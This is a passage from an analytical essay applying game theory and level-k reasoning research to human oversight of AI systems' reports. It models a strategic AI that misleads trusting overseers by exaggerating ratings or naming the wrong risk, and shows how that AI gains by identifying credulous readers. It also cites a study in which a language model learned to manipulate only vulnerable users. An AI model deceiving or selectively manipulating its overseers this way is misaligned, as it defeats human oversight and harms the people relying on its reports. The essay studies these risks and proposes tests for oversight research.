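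In the second population, the same sum is 0.78, so the second plan would be better if Sophisticated receivers always checked payments. But 90% of senders are now Sophisticated, and if they all named payments and rushed search, careful receivers would start checking search. The sender therefore mixes the two plans, following the first 92% of the time and the second 8%. Careful receivers who hear "payments" check search 55% of the time. At these rates neither side can gain by changing. The sender earns 1.4 × 0.45, or 0.63, and the believer loses about 1.30.

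The payoff formulas in Crawford's slides give slightly different figures for this case, 0.64 for the sender and 1.32 for the believer. In those formulas, careful receivers always check payments. But then the sender would earn 0.85 from the second plan and only 0.63 from the first, so it would have no reason to mix them. The slides' formulas for the other two populations match the table.

In the third population, everyone gets the standard payoff. After either message, 42% of all receivers check search, because the careful receivers adjust to the message. All the believers and 19% of careful receivers check search when the sender names search, while all the inverters and 53% of careful receivers check it when the sender names payments. The sender then earns 0.58 whatever it announces and whatever it rushes. It mixes so that payments are the rushed part 42% of the time after either message.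 A receiver therefore loses 0.58 on average whichever part she checks, and trusting the message does believers no harm because it carries no information.

### Where the protection starts

As the share of believers falls, the sender's gain declines smoothly, but a believer's loss hardly changes until believers make up less than 1/(1 + a) of all receivers. When a is 1.4, this threshold is just under 42%. Below it, her loss drops from about 1.30 to 0.58.

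Above the threshold, naming search and rushing payments earns the sender a × r_b, which is more than the standard payoff even if every careful receiver checks payments. Careful receivers have no stronger response, so the sender keeps using the plan. When there are fewer believers, the plan works less often, but each believer the sender meets still loses the full 1.4 points.

Below the threshold, if careful receivers always checked payments, the plan would earn the sender less than the standard payoff. The sender would do better to name search and actually rush search, which those receivers would miss. Careful receivers must therefore check search some of the time. Both sides mix after both messages only at this point, so the announcement no longer conveys any information.

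The threshold depends on how much more harm a missed fault does in payments than in search. If it does four times as much, believers must make up less than 20% of receivers. If the harm is nearly the same, any share under half is enough.

Protection depends on the size of the largest simple group, not on the number of careful readers. With a at 1.4, a population of 40% believers, 40% inverters and 20% Sophisticated receivers is fully protected, because any message that misleads the believers puts the inverters on guard. A population with 45% believers isn't fully protected, even with 40% Sophisticated receivers.

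Protecting careless receivers also raises the loss of careful ones, from 0 in the first population to 0.58 in the third, because they can no longer always check payments. The average loss across all receivers still falls, from about 0.95 in the first population to 0.62 in the second and 0.58 in the third.

### Can careful and careless readers coexist?

If careful readers do better, one would expect careless readers to copy them or drop out. Crawford suggests that Sophisticated types would spread only until the population is in or near the protected region, where all types do equally well. Careful and careless players could then coexist indefinitely.

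But careful reading takes effort. In the second population, it saves an engineer 1.23 points per report compared with believing the system. In the third it saves her nothing, so she would do better to avoid the effort, believe the system and rely on her colleagues to be careful. Some of them would reason the same way, and the share of believers would rise back towards the threshold. This is probably why Crawford wrote "in or near" and added that the position depends on costs.

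He based the suggestion on Conlisk's *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence* (2001), which presents an evolutionary model of a population whose members prey on one another using a skill that requires resources. In one of its examples, "tricksters" and "suckers" coexist in the long run. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) describes a similar population that plays rock-paper-scissors. Players with more reasoning ability beat those with less, but the gain only offsets the resources the extra ability requires.

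Coexistence therefore doesn't show that the careless are safe. In Crawford's protected region they lose no more than anyone else, whereas in Heller and Mohlin's population they lose to every cleverer opponent and survive because they are spared the effort of being clever. One difference is that Heller and Mohlin let the deceiver see exactly whom it is facing. They report similar results for a version in which it must use the same deception on everyone, but those results concern which populations are stable rather than how much the weaker players lose.

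Conlisk also found that raising the cost of a level of competence does not change the share of the population at that level. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss subtracts 1 point and playing rock always subtracts another 0.3 points. Rock can then survive only if it meets more scissors and less paper. The population settles at 43% scissors, 23% paper and 33% rock, so rock's share is the same as before. By the same logic, making careful reading easier might not produce more careful readers. But the result applies to symmetric games, in which any player can prey on any other, so it may not carry over to overseers and AI systems, whose roles are fixed and different.

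Without Sophisticated players, the population may not settle at all. In the model of Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, senders report a coin toss, either truthfully or not, and receivers believe or disbelieve them. Players copy others in the same role who earned more. If x is the share of liars and y the share of believers, then in a very large population

dx/dt is proportional to x(1 − x)(2y − 1), and

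dy/dt is proportional to −y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Lying spreads while more than half the receivers believe the senders, and belief declines while more than half the senders lie, so the shares of liars and believers cycle around one half forever. In a finite population, however, chance eventually eliminates one strategy on each side, and one possible result is that every sender lies and every receiver believes. Vieira and Fontanari found that the side with more at stake is more likely to lose. Overseers who imitate their more successful colleagues therefore can't count on reaching Crawford's protected region.

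### When the system knows its reader

The protection depends on the sender not being able to tell receivers apart before it writes. In the third population, suppose the system recognises each type. It names search to believers, names payments to inverters, and rushes payments in both cases, gaining 1.4 points each time. Against careful receivers it can still earn only the standard 0.58. Its average gain is

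0.40 × 1.4 + 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.91,

up from 0.58. A believer now loses 1.4 points to 95% of senders, or 1.33 on average. This is as much as in the first population, where 70% of receivers were believers. It would be the same if she were the only believer in the company, because careful colleagues can't affect what the system writes to her.

The protection weakens even if the system can only partly distinguish believers from everyone else. Suppose some cue, such as a habit of approving reports quickly, applies to 60% of believers and 30% of everyone else. Believers make up 30% of the population but 46% of the people with the cue, which is above the threshold. The system can treat that group separately and earn at least 1.4 × 0.46, or 0.65, from it, whatever the group's careful members do. With these numbers, any cue more than five-thirds as common among believers as among others raises believers'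 share of the group above the threshold.

An experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) suggests that training can produce this kind of selectivity. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users talked to it as they would to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and behave appropriately with everyone else. If it had been forced to treat all users alike, it would have gained little from encouraging such habits, because so few users rewarded it.

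The experiment made vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise. Another model wrote the users' backgrounds and was told to imply that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The chatbot also gave bad advice rather than a false report. But Williams and colleagues didn't tell the chatbot to look for vulnerable users, and it didn't need a theory of how they reason. It only needed to link certain cues to better ratings.

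Crawford's assumption roughly fits a system that writes one report for a pool of unknown reviewers. It fits less well when a coding assistant has worked with the same engineer for months, because the assistant may have a record of everything she has questioned or let through. How well such records reveal a person's depth of reasoning is a separate question, but the calculation above shows that the system doesn't need a precise estimate of it.

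### What the careful have to know

Careful overseers also need to know how common strategic systems are. Suppose they believe that only 5% of systems are strategic and that the rest are split evenly between liars and truthtellers, when in fact 90% are strategic. In the third population they would check payments every time, because they expect nearly every system to rush payments. A strategic system that understood this would name payments and rush search. It would earn 0.90 from both believers and careful overseers. Careful overseers would then lose 0.90 per report instead of 0.58, which is more than they would lose by ignoring the messages and mixing at the standard rates.

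Full protection is possible only if most senders are strategic. Simple senders always rush payments, and the message loses its meaning only if payments are the rushed part 42% of the time. So simple senders can make up at most 42% of the total, and at least 58% must be Sophisticated. If only half were Sophisticated and the rest were split evenly, believers in the third population would lose 0.70 and careful receivers 0.50, so careful receivers would again have an advantage that didn't extend to believers.

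The idea of a known share of strategic senders is harder to apply to AI systems than to a crowd of unrelated people. If one model writes all of a company's reports, its copies will probably behave similarly, so the true share is likely to be close to zero or one. An overseer can instead use the probability that the model is strategic. But if she thinks that unlikely, her best response in Crawford's game is to accept the risk, and if the model does turn out to be strategic, it misleads both her and her careless colleagues.

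On a committee, whether careful overseers can protect careless ones also depends on who is in the majority. *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-Receiver Games* (Landi and Colucci, 2008) models many receivers who read the same message and decide by majority vote between two options that look equally good in advance. If more than half of them are believers, or more than half are inverters, a strategic sender can always get the outcome it prefers. Because the vote binds everyone, careful members can't protect even themselves.

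The strategic sender can also win when one simple type makes up more than half of all senders. For example, if most senders tell the truth, careful voters are right to believe what they hear, so the strategic sender lies. The vote becomes a toss-up only if no simple type makes up more than half of either side.

### When interests partly agree

Landi and Colucci also studied a sender whose interests might coincide with the receivers'. If their interests are more likely than not to coincide, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals which option it prefers and the receivers choose it. The receivers benefit on average, but they lose whenever interests conflict. Careful receivers follow the advice too, so they do not protect the careless ones in those cases.

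In the exaggeration game, careful readers can make things worse for careless ones. Suppose a share p of the readers are believers, and the rest are Sophisticated and subtract exactly what the system adds. Assume squared losses, a scale with no upper limit, and a system that can't tell the two types of reader apart.

Let x be the amount that careful readers expect the system to add, and m the amount it actually adds. Believers overshoot the true quality by m and careful readers by m − x, while the system wants both to overshoot by its bias, b. It therefore chooses m to minimise

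p(m − b)² + (1 − p)(m − x − b)²,

which gives m = b + (1 − p)x. The careful readers' expectation is correct when x = m, and solving for m then gives

m = b/p.

The system adds b if everyone is a believer, 2.5b if 40% are, and 10b if 10% are. Careful readers subtract whatever it adds and get the right answer, but believers overshoot by the full amount. Because careful readers end up b below the system's target, it has a reason to keep adding more until the believers' overshoot is too large even for its own purposes.

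Until the ratings reach the top of the scale, more care among some overseers makes trusting the ratings more harmful for the others. The opposite happens in Crawford's protected region. When a system rates code from 1 to 10 for an engineer who also wants good code to reach customers, the situation is closer to this game than to one in which the engineer loses whenever the system gains.

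## What sets the relative depth of a person and an AI system

The models so far take each player's level as given, but a person or an AI system may reason more deeply in some situations than in others. It helps to distinguish the depth a player is capable of, the depth they use, and the depth they attribute to the other player.

Only the last two decide who is a step ahead. In the exaggeration game, the engineer's release was A = S + (g − k + 1)b, where g is the level the system attributes to her and k is the level she uses. Neither side's capability appears in the formula. A system that could reason ten steps ahead might still mistake a believer for a level-3 reader. It would add 4b to the true quality, and she would release the code more widely than even the system's objective favours. Capability still sets an upper limit on each player's level, because players can't respond to reasoning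 they can't follow.

### When another step is worth the effort

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, explain depth by weighing costs against benefits. Let c(k) be the mental effort of the k-th step of reasoning and v(k) the value the player sees in taking it. The player stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

Alaoui and Penta call this stopping point the player's cognitive bound. The costs reflect the player's ability, and the values depend only on the payoffs. Higher stakes can therefore deepen a player's reasoning but never make it shallower. They claim only that people behave as if they did this calculation.

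The player looks only one step ahead, since she can't know what she would learn from steps she hasn't taken. She may therefore stop right before a step that would have made the rest easy. The effort a step takes can fall as well as rise, and someone who sees the pattern can continue it indefinitely with almost no effort.

A player doesn't always reason as far as her bound allows. If she can manage five steps but thinks her opponent takes two, she takes three. If she thinks her opponent reasons further than she can, she stops at her own bound, because she can't imagine steps she hasn't worked out herself. Telling an engineer that the system is very clever can therefore raise her level only as far as her bound.

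Alaoui and Penta tested the theory on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. Two players each named a whole number from 11 to 20 and received that many tokens, worth five euro cents each. A player who named exactly one less than the other got a bonus of 20 tokens, and a tie gave both players 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on, so lower numbers indicate more steps of reasoning.

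The researchers varied the size of the bonus and what students knew about their opponents. Some students learned whether their opponent studied sciences or humanities, and others learned whether the opponent had scored high or low on a test. Students took more steps of reasoning when the bonus was larger and when they thought the opponent was more sophisticated. What they knew about the opponent made more difference when the bonus was small.

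These results don't show whether ability or beliefs about their opponents limited the students. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, separated the two with a tutorial that explained the strategic structure of the game but gave no information about how other people play. The students then played again, against opponents who hadn't seen the tutorial. If only her beliefs had limited a student's earlier choice, the tutorial should not have changed it. For a large share of students who faced opponents they considered more sophisticated, ability had been the limit.

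### An overseer with three hundred reports

An engineer who approves routine changes all day has good reason to stop reasoning early. Suppose she needs two minutes to work out how the system might inflate its ratings, five more to work out how it might allow for her suspicion, and twelve more for the next step. If reversing a misjudged release takes at most one minute, she skips all three steps and believes the rating. If it takes six minutes, she works through the first two. The system may inflate its ratings by the same amount in both cases.

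She would reason further if she decided once how to read all the reports. Saving one minute on each of 300 reports comes to five hours, which would justify all three steps. Alaoui and Penta model a single game, so their theory doesn't settle whether a busy person weighs each report separately or all of them together. And if she works out a discount once and applies it to every report, the system can learn that discount.

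For an AI system, extra steps of reasoning take computing time. The developer decides how much to allow, so the system may take many steps over a report that its reader spends ten seconds on. The system may also take few steps, since a company may run a cheaper version of a model that tested well when it was allowed more computing time.

### What each side expects of the other

The Barcelona results suggest that low stakes make beliefs about the opponent more important. If so, an overseer's assumptions about AI systems matter a great deal. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied such assumptions in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. In April 2024, they asked 72 students to play the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, in groups of three, for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT (version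 3.5) and Claude (version 2).

Students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. The share who chose 0, the equilibrium answer, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. The order of play may explain part of the difference, because students always played against the models later. In the three sessions where students practised on similar games before playing against people, the gap in average guesses fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

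The students overestimated these models, both of which had chosen 50. The mistake did them no harm, since any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. But an engineer who overestimates a sender will hold back good code.

Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four others expected cooperation, with everyone choosing 0 and sharing the prize. These numbers are small, but the difference matters for oversight. An engineer who thinks a system is clever has a reason to discount its reports if she also thinks it is self-interested. If she thinks it is cooperative, she has a reason to believe them, however many steps she can reason.

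Language models can also play differently against people than against other AI models. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on the same guessing game, 50 times for each of three kinds of opponent. Seven models, mostly older or smaller, showed no clear or consistent difference between opponents. For the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. The students' high opinion of their AI opponents would have been more accurate a year and a half later.

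In a large group, 20 is the best guess if the others average 30, and the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment guessed 29 on average when playing one another. These models therefore attributed roughly the right depth to people, at least in this game. Kim interprets the different guesses as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could produce them just by expecting people and machines to play differently.

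### Depth when the opponent's level is given

Many games can't measure depth because players at different levels make the same choice. In the game where the engineer could check either payments or search, for instance, a very wary reader acted like a trusting one. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, rule this out by requiring that each level, from 0 up to the greatest depth tested, lead to a different choice.

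They built four games to meet this condition:

- In a modified 11–20 game, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less.
- In an auction for a prize worth 12, both players pay their bids, whoever wins.
- In a demand game, two players claim shares of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the smaller claim is paid at 80% and the larger gets nothing.
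- In a new game, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, or 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour.

The ring game tests whether a model is only continuing a pattern. Its sequence of choices starts 20, 17, 14, 11, so a model that just keeps subtracting 3 would answer 8 next. But if both neighbours choose 11, 8 earns 18 points, 20 earns 20 and 18 earns 21, so the right answer is 18.

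Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models, with 20 trials at each depth from 1 to 10. The model was either told in the prompt how the opponent reasoned or could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included some random variation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with the description and then with past choices from the least random version.

| Model | Modified 11–20 | Auction | Demand game | Ring game |
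|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

Three of the four models were right 71% to 93% of the time when given a description of the opponent. People rarely reason this deeply. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) reports that 84% of subjects in Arad and Rubinstein's original 11–20 game chose numbers that fit levels 0 to 3.

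Sonnet's low scores don't necessarily show a limit on its depth. Beyond depth 4, its answers were usually exactly one level short, and when it wrote out its steps, each best response was correct but it took one step too few. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the prompts described the opponent's thinking in ordinary language, and the model had to count the levels itself. From level 4 upwards, they stated the level and explained what it meant. Since the model has to play one level above its opponent, the wording changed just as the required depth went from 4 to 5, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of wording and depth. An answer one level short is the opponent's own choice, so Sonnet may have been playing as the opponent rather than against it.

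The condition with past choices is closer to oversight, because nobody tells a deployed system its reader's level. Accuracy in that condition fell to 18% or less in the auction and 2.5% or less in the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar attribute the drop to the difficulty of inferring an opponent's level from its play, but their scoring may be partly responsible. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to the choice a level-k opponent makes without the randomness. The past choices also included other numbers, which a sensible player would take into account.

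For example, suppose the opponent in the auction is at level 5 and its choices vary as they did in the experiment. The answer scored as correct is a bid of 6, which earns 3.0 points on average, but a bid of 7 earns 3.9. In the demand game, the answer scored as correct is 14, which earns 5.5 points, but 12 earns 8.4. A model that responded well to everything it was shown would therefore be one level off the scored answer in the auction and two levels off in the demand game. Consistent with this, if answers one level off also count as correct, accuracy rises to between 78% and 90% in the auction but stays at 6% or less in the demand game.

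The prompts in this condition did not mention levels or what the opponent might be thinking, but the models sometimes wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's choice. Sonnet did so in 6% of trials, Qwen in 28%, Gemma in 39% and DeepSeek in 66%. These percentages are better evidence of the depth models use without prompting than the accuracy figures are. All four models were more accurate in the trials where they reasoned this way, though that doesn't prove the reasoning made them more accurate.

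### One level for a whole game

An overseer deals with the same system many times, so it also matters whether the system changes its level as it learns about her. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, claims that language models do not change level. In this account, a model retrieves a level its training associates with a type of game and keeps it throughout.

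Teo tested six sizes of the open model family Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Combining size with four other settings, such as output randomness, gave 360 versions. In the main game, four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so each token contributed helped the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off.

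People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less. In the data Teo used for comparison, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, which suggests it was sensitive to the type of game. But when told in the prompt that it was the final round, it kept contributing as before at four of the five randomness settings.

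These results show that the models' behaviour was steady, but they don't establish that their reasoning level was. Because a contributed token returns only 0.4 to the contributor whatever the others do, a selfish player at any level above 0 contributes nothing. The game therefore fails Zhang and Sarkar's condition, and contributions measure willingness to cooperate rather than depth. The other three players were also copies of the same model, so a model that updated its beliefs would have had little reason to change its behaviour.

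Teo also used the guessing game, which does measure depth, but each model played it only once. Larger models generally made lower guesses, but only after Teo excluded two of the six sizes, including the largest, which always guessed 44.44. That number is 100 multiplied by two-thirds twice, which suggests two steps of reasoning from the highest possible number. The usual scale starts from an average of 50, so on that scale the guess counts as less than one step.

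If Teo is right, a discount that matches the system's exaggeration will keep working. I would not rely on this with current systems, because Teo notes that stronger models in another 2026 benchmark did stop cooperating in the last round. Teo suggests that planning backward from a known end may appear only in models larger than the ones Teo tested.

### Reasoning or recall?

There are simple reasons to expect AI systems to out-reason their overseers. A sender needs to reason only one step further than the overseer, and overseers with many reports to read will often reason one step or none. Three of the four models in Zhang and Sarkar's study could follow an opponent's reasoning for up to ten steps with few errors. Kim's results suggest that many models can also estimate reasonably well how far people reason, so they wouldn't lose their advantage by assuming that readers reason as deeply as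 they do.

These tests may, however, measure something easier than predicting an overseer. Decades of published results describe how people play the guessing game and the 11–20 game, so a model that guesses 20 against humans may be recalling those results. Zhang and Sarkar cite work in which models did much worse on randomly generated payoffs than on well-known games, and other work in which models kept giving the standard answer after the payoffs changed and made it wrong. In their own study, the models received complete rules, a request to think step by step and, in the condition with the best results, a description of the opponent, so high accuracy there may show mainly that a model can follow instructions.

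The ring game was new, and three models still got 71% to 87% of its answers right when they had the description, so recall doesn't explain everything. These models could evidently work through several steps. There is much less evidence about how deeply they reason without instructions, and no model in these experiments had to report to a person and work out for itself how that person would read the report.

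Recall might also be enough to put a system one step ahead, for instance if its training text contains many examples of busy readers trusting confident ratings. The difference from reasoning would appear when the engineer changed how she read the reports, since a system that relied on recall would be slower to adjust. (Training on human approval can also produce misleading reports without any strategic depth.)

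### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of the depth gap would use a reporting task with unfamiliar numbers. For example, a system with a bias of 8 points toward wider release could rate code from 0 to 100 for an engineer who chooses how widely to release it. Each extra level would add 8 points to the rating, so the levels would be easy to tell apart except near the top of the scale. A choice between approving and rejecting would not distinguish the levels.

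The test should separately measure the depth of reasoning each side uses and the depth it attributes to the other. Before seeing any reports, the engineer would predict how the system would rate code of a given quality. The system would predict how widely she would release code with a given rating. The prompts would not mention levels, and their wording would stay the same throughout.

The researchers would know the true quality, so they could calculate (A − S)/b for each release. This equals g − k + 1, so it is 1 when the system is exactly one step ahead and 0 when the engineer recovers the truth. The researchers would need to average the results for each engineer separately, so that gains from some readers don't hide losses from others. (Working out a particular person's level from such data is harder than this suggests.)

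The system would send only a number, to separate depth from eloquence. Some engineers would receive ratings from a program that had the same information but always told the truth, to separate depth from superior knowledge. The engineers would also need realistic workloads, since someone with one report and an hour to study it will reason further than someone with three hundred reports. Giving half of the engineers a tutorial like Alaoui and Penta's would show whether ability or belief was limiting them.

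Finally, the engineers would change the discount they apply to the ratings halfway through, for instance by subtracting 16 points instead of 8. If the system kept adding the same amount, it would be a static player of the kind Teo describes. If its ratings rose by another 8 points, it would be adjusting to its readers, and the number of reports this took would show how long a new discount protects them.

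## Whether data can reveal how deeply people reason

An engineer who has reviewed a coding system's work for a year leaves a long record of the ratings she read and the releases she chose. Economists estimate levels of reasoning from similar records, although theirs come from laboratory games with known payoffs. Their methods describe groups fairly well but are much less reliable at predicting how deeply one person will reason in a new situation.

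### Estimating a level from choices

To estimate a person's level, researchers first work out what someone at each level would choose in several games. People don't always make the choice their level implies, so the researchers also specify how errors occur. They then calculate how probable the person's actual choices would be at each level, and assign the level that makes those choices most probable.

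Suppose an engineer playing the exaggeration game either believes each rating, subtracts 1 from it or subtracts 2. She follows her rule 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four releases at random, so each of those has a 5% chance. She reads ratings of 3, 4 and 4, and chooses releases of 2, 3 and 4.

| Rule | Predicted releases | Probability of her actual releases |
|---|---|---|
| Believes | 3, 4, 4 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.002 |
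| Subtracts 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.032 |
| Subtracts 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0001 |

Her choices are 16 times as probable if she subtracts 1 as if she believes. The probability that she subtracts 1 also depends on how common it is for engineers to do so. If 60% of engineers believe and 40% subtract 1, these three releases raise the probability that she subtracts 1 from 40% to 91%.

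Researchers usually estimate the error rate instead of assuming it. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014) assume that a player makes exactly the choice her level predicts with probability ε. Otherwise, she picks each option with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the payoff she expects from it given her level's beliefs. The larger λ is, the less often she picks options with low expected payoffs. For each level, they find the values of ε and λ that best fit her choices, and then compare the levels.

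A mixture model estimates how common each level is without assigning anyone to a level. If w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the shares of people at levels 0, 1 and 2, the probability of seeing one person's choices is

w₀P₀ + w₁P₁ + w₂P₂,

where P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of those choices at each level. The researchers look for the shares that make the choices of the whole group most probable. These shares can be accurate even if nobody can tell which people belong to which level.

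### Why one choice can fit several levels

Some choices are right for more than one level. When the bias is 1, a level-2 receiver who reads a 5 should choose 4, but a level-1 receiver does equally well by choosing 4 or 5. An engineer who releases at 4 after a rating of 5 could therefore be at either level, even if she does so a hundred times.

Errors create more overlap between levels. In one of Georganas and colleagues' games, a player picks a number from 100 to 500 and earns more the closer it is to 0.7 times the opponent's number. The opponent picks from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the player's number. A level-1 player expects the opponent to average 600, so she picks 420. A level-2 player expects the opponent to pick 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of the player's range, so she picks 273. A level-3 player expects 546 and picks 382.

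Someone who picks 400 could be a level-1 player whose pick is 20 too low or a level-3 player whose pick is 18 too high. A second game can help separate these explanations. If she swaps roles with the other player, levels 1, 2 and 3 should pick 390, 546 and 355. If she picks 360, level 3 is the better explanation.

The method can also favour some levels for purely statistical reasons. A level-1 player thinks the opponent might pick anything, so no guess looks very bad to her, and a wide range of guesses fits level 1 with some error. Players at higher levels expect a particular number, so only guesses near one value fit them well. Georganas and colleagues point out that this would inflate the number of people classified as level 1 even if everyone chose at random. Some people may therefore be classified as level 1 only because no other level fitted their guesses.

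Even a correct label describes only the depth of reasoning a person used. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, therefore treat a level estimated from choices as a lower bound on how deeply she can reason. They add that a dislike of lying or a concern for fairness can also change her choices, and researchers who ignore these motives may mistake their effects for a difference in depth.

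### Whether people keep the same level

If depth of reasoning were a stable trait, an estimate from one game would help predict a person's level in another. Georganas and colleagues tested this with 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University, who played six guessing games like the one above and four "undercutting" games, all without feedback. In an undercutting game, a player can win $10 from the opponent by naming a number exactly one lower. In one version, with numbers from 1 to 7, level-1 players name 4, level-2 players name 3 and level-3 players name 2, while the equilibrium choice is 1.

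The table shows how often a person's estimated level was the same in two games or families of games. The next column shows how often the levels would have matched if people had drawn them at random each time. The last column, calculated from the study's results, shows how often guessing the most common level for everyone would be right.

| Comparison | Same level | Same level by chance | Everyone assigned the most common level |
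|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting family with guessing family | 27.3% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| One undercutting game with another | 57.6% | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| One guessing game with another | 34.7% | 31.1% | 49.0% |

People's levels were fairly stable among the undercutting games but were not significantly related to their levels in the guessing games. The correlation was 0.177, and if there were no relationship, a correlation at least that large would still arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.562). People's rank order was no more stable. When two people's levels differed in both families of games, the person with the higher level in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to have the lower level in the guessing games.

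The last column matters most for predicting an individual's behaviour. A system that estimated each student's level from the undercutting games and expected the same level in the guessing games would have been right 27% of the time. It would have done better to ignore the individual estimates and assume that everyone was at level 1, which would have been right half the time.

Georganas and colleagues suggest that people approach unfamiliar games in several ways, and that only some games prompt them to reason in levels. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had found stronger support for levels in an earlier experiment with the same kind of guessing game. There, 49% of guesses exactly matched the prediction for some level, compared with 14% in the experiment by Georganas and colleagues at Ohio State. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's subjects had received longer instructions and had to pass a test on finding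 best responses. An overseer is probably more like the Ohio State students, because she doesn't have to pass such a test before reading a report.

Tests of general ability didn't help much either. The students took five short tests, covering IQ, memory, resistance to tempting wrong answers, skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a bidding problem. Scores on the eye test differed between levels in the undercutting games, and scores on the tempting-answers test differed between levels in the guessing games. No test distinguished the levels in both families of games, so a sender couldn't infer from a high score how an overseer reads reports.

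### Are the changes real?

Part of the apparent instability could come from errors in the estimates. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) set out to address this problem in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*. The figures below come from an earlier version of their study, which illustrates the problem with an example. If everyone has a fixed level, and researchers estimate it in five kinds of game and are right 90% of the time, 41% of people will appear to change level at least once.

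Cooper and colleagues therefore designed games to detect changes of level without estimating anyone's level. They asked 224 students at the University of Valencia to play 20 games, in five families of four. The games within each family differed only in two numbers, one affecting the player's own payoffs and the other affecting the opponent's.

In one family of games, for example, each player claims an amount from 110 to 200. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. Each player's bonus and penalty are the same size, either 20 or 80, but that size can differ between the players. A level-1 player, who expects the opponent to claim at random, should claim 160 or 170 if her own bonus is 20, and 110 if it is 80. The opponent's bonus doesn't affect her choice. A level-2 player expects the opponent to reason this way, so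 she responds to the opponent's bonus. She has little reason to respond to her own, because she always wants to claim just below the opponent.

A player with a fixed level should therefore respond to her own payoffs or the opponent's, but not to both. In each of the three families that allowed this test, just over half of the students responded to changes in their own payoffs as level-1 players would. But only about a fifth did so without ever responding to the opponent's payoffs as level-2 players would. Only one of the 224 students passed this stricter test in all three families.

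Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result. In the last two families, some options were worse than another option whatever the opponent did, and students avoided them at least 92% of the time, even at the end of a long session. Students who did better on a test of reasoning with patterns tended to use higher levels, but they weren't more consistent.

Cooper and colleagues also fitted a mixture model that allowed for errors and for people who switch levels. It placed 89% of the population in the switching groups, with 43% drawing a new level for every game and 46% keeping one level within a family of games but able to change between families. The share who kept one level within a family is much higher than the direct test suggests, so errors explain some of the apparent switching, but not most of the changes between families.

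Another possible explanation is that people reason consistently but expect different things of their opponents in different games. Chen and colleagues tested this by having people play guessing games and "ring" games against computer players. The participants knew the computers were fully rational, so they all had the same belief about their opponents and no reason to be kind or fair. In a ring game, four players form a circle, and each player's payoff depends on the next player's choices.

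When participants played against computer players, about 38% showed the same depth in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than chance would produce. When they played against choices that other people had made, the share was no higher than chance. Participants' rank order was also more stable against the computer players. Of two participants picked at random, the one who reasoned further in one kind of game was more than three times as likely to reason further in the other as to reason less far.

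Chen and colleagues conclude that strategic ability may be a lasting trait when people's beliefs about their opponent are held fixed. This seems plausible for ability, but more than 60% of participants still changed their measured depth under that condition. A test against a perfectly rational computer also measures roughly the deepest reasoning a person can do, whereas the sender in the exaggeration game needs to know the depth the receiver actually uses.

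### Predicting a choice without finding a level

A group's behaviour can be predictable even when its members are inconsistent. Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four families of games, and it predicted overall behaviour in the fifth well. The share of people using each level stayed roughly constant, although individuals moved between levels. A system that writes one report for many readers may need to know only these shares.

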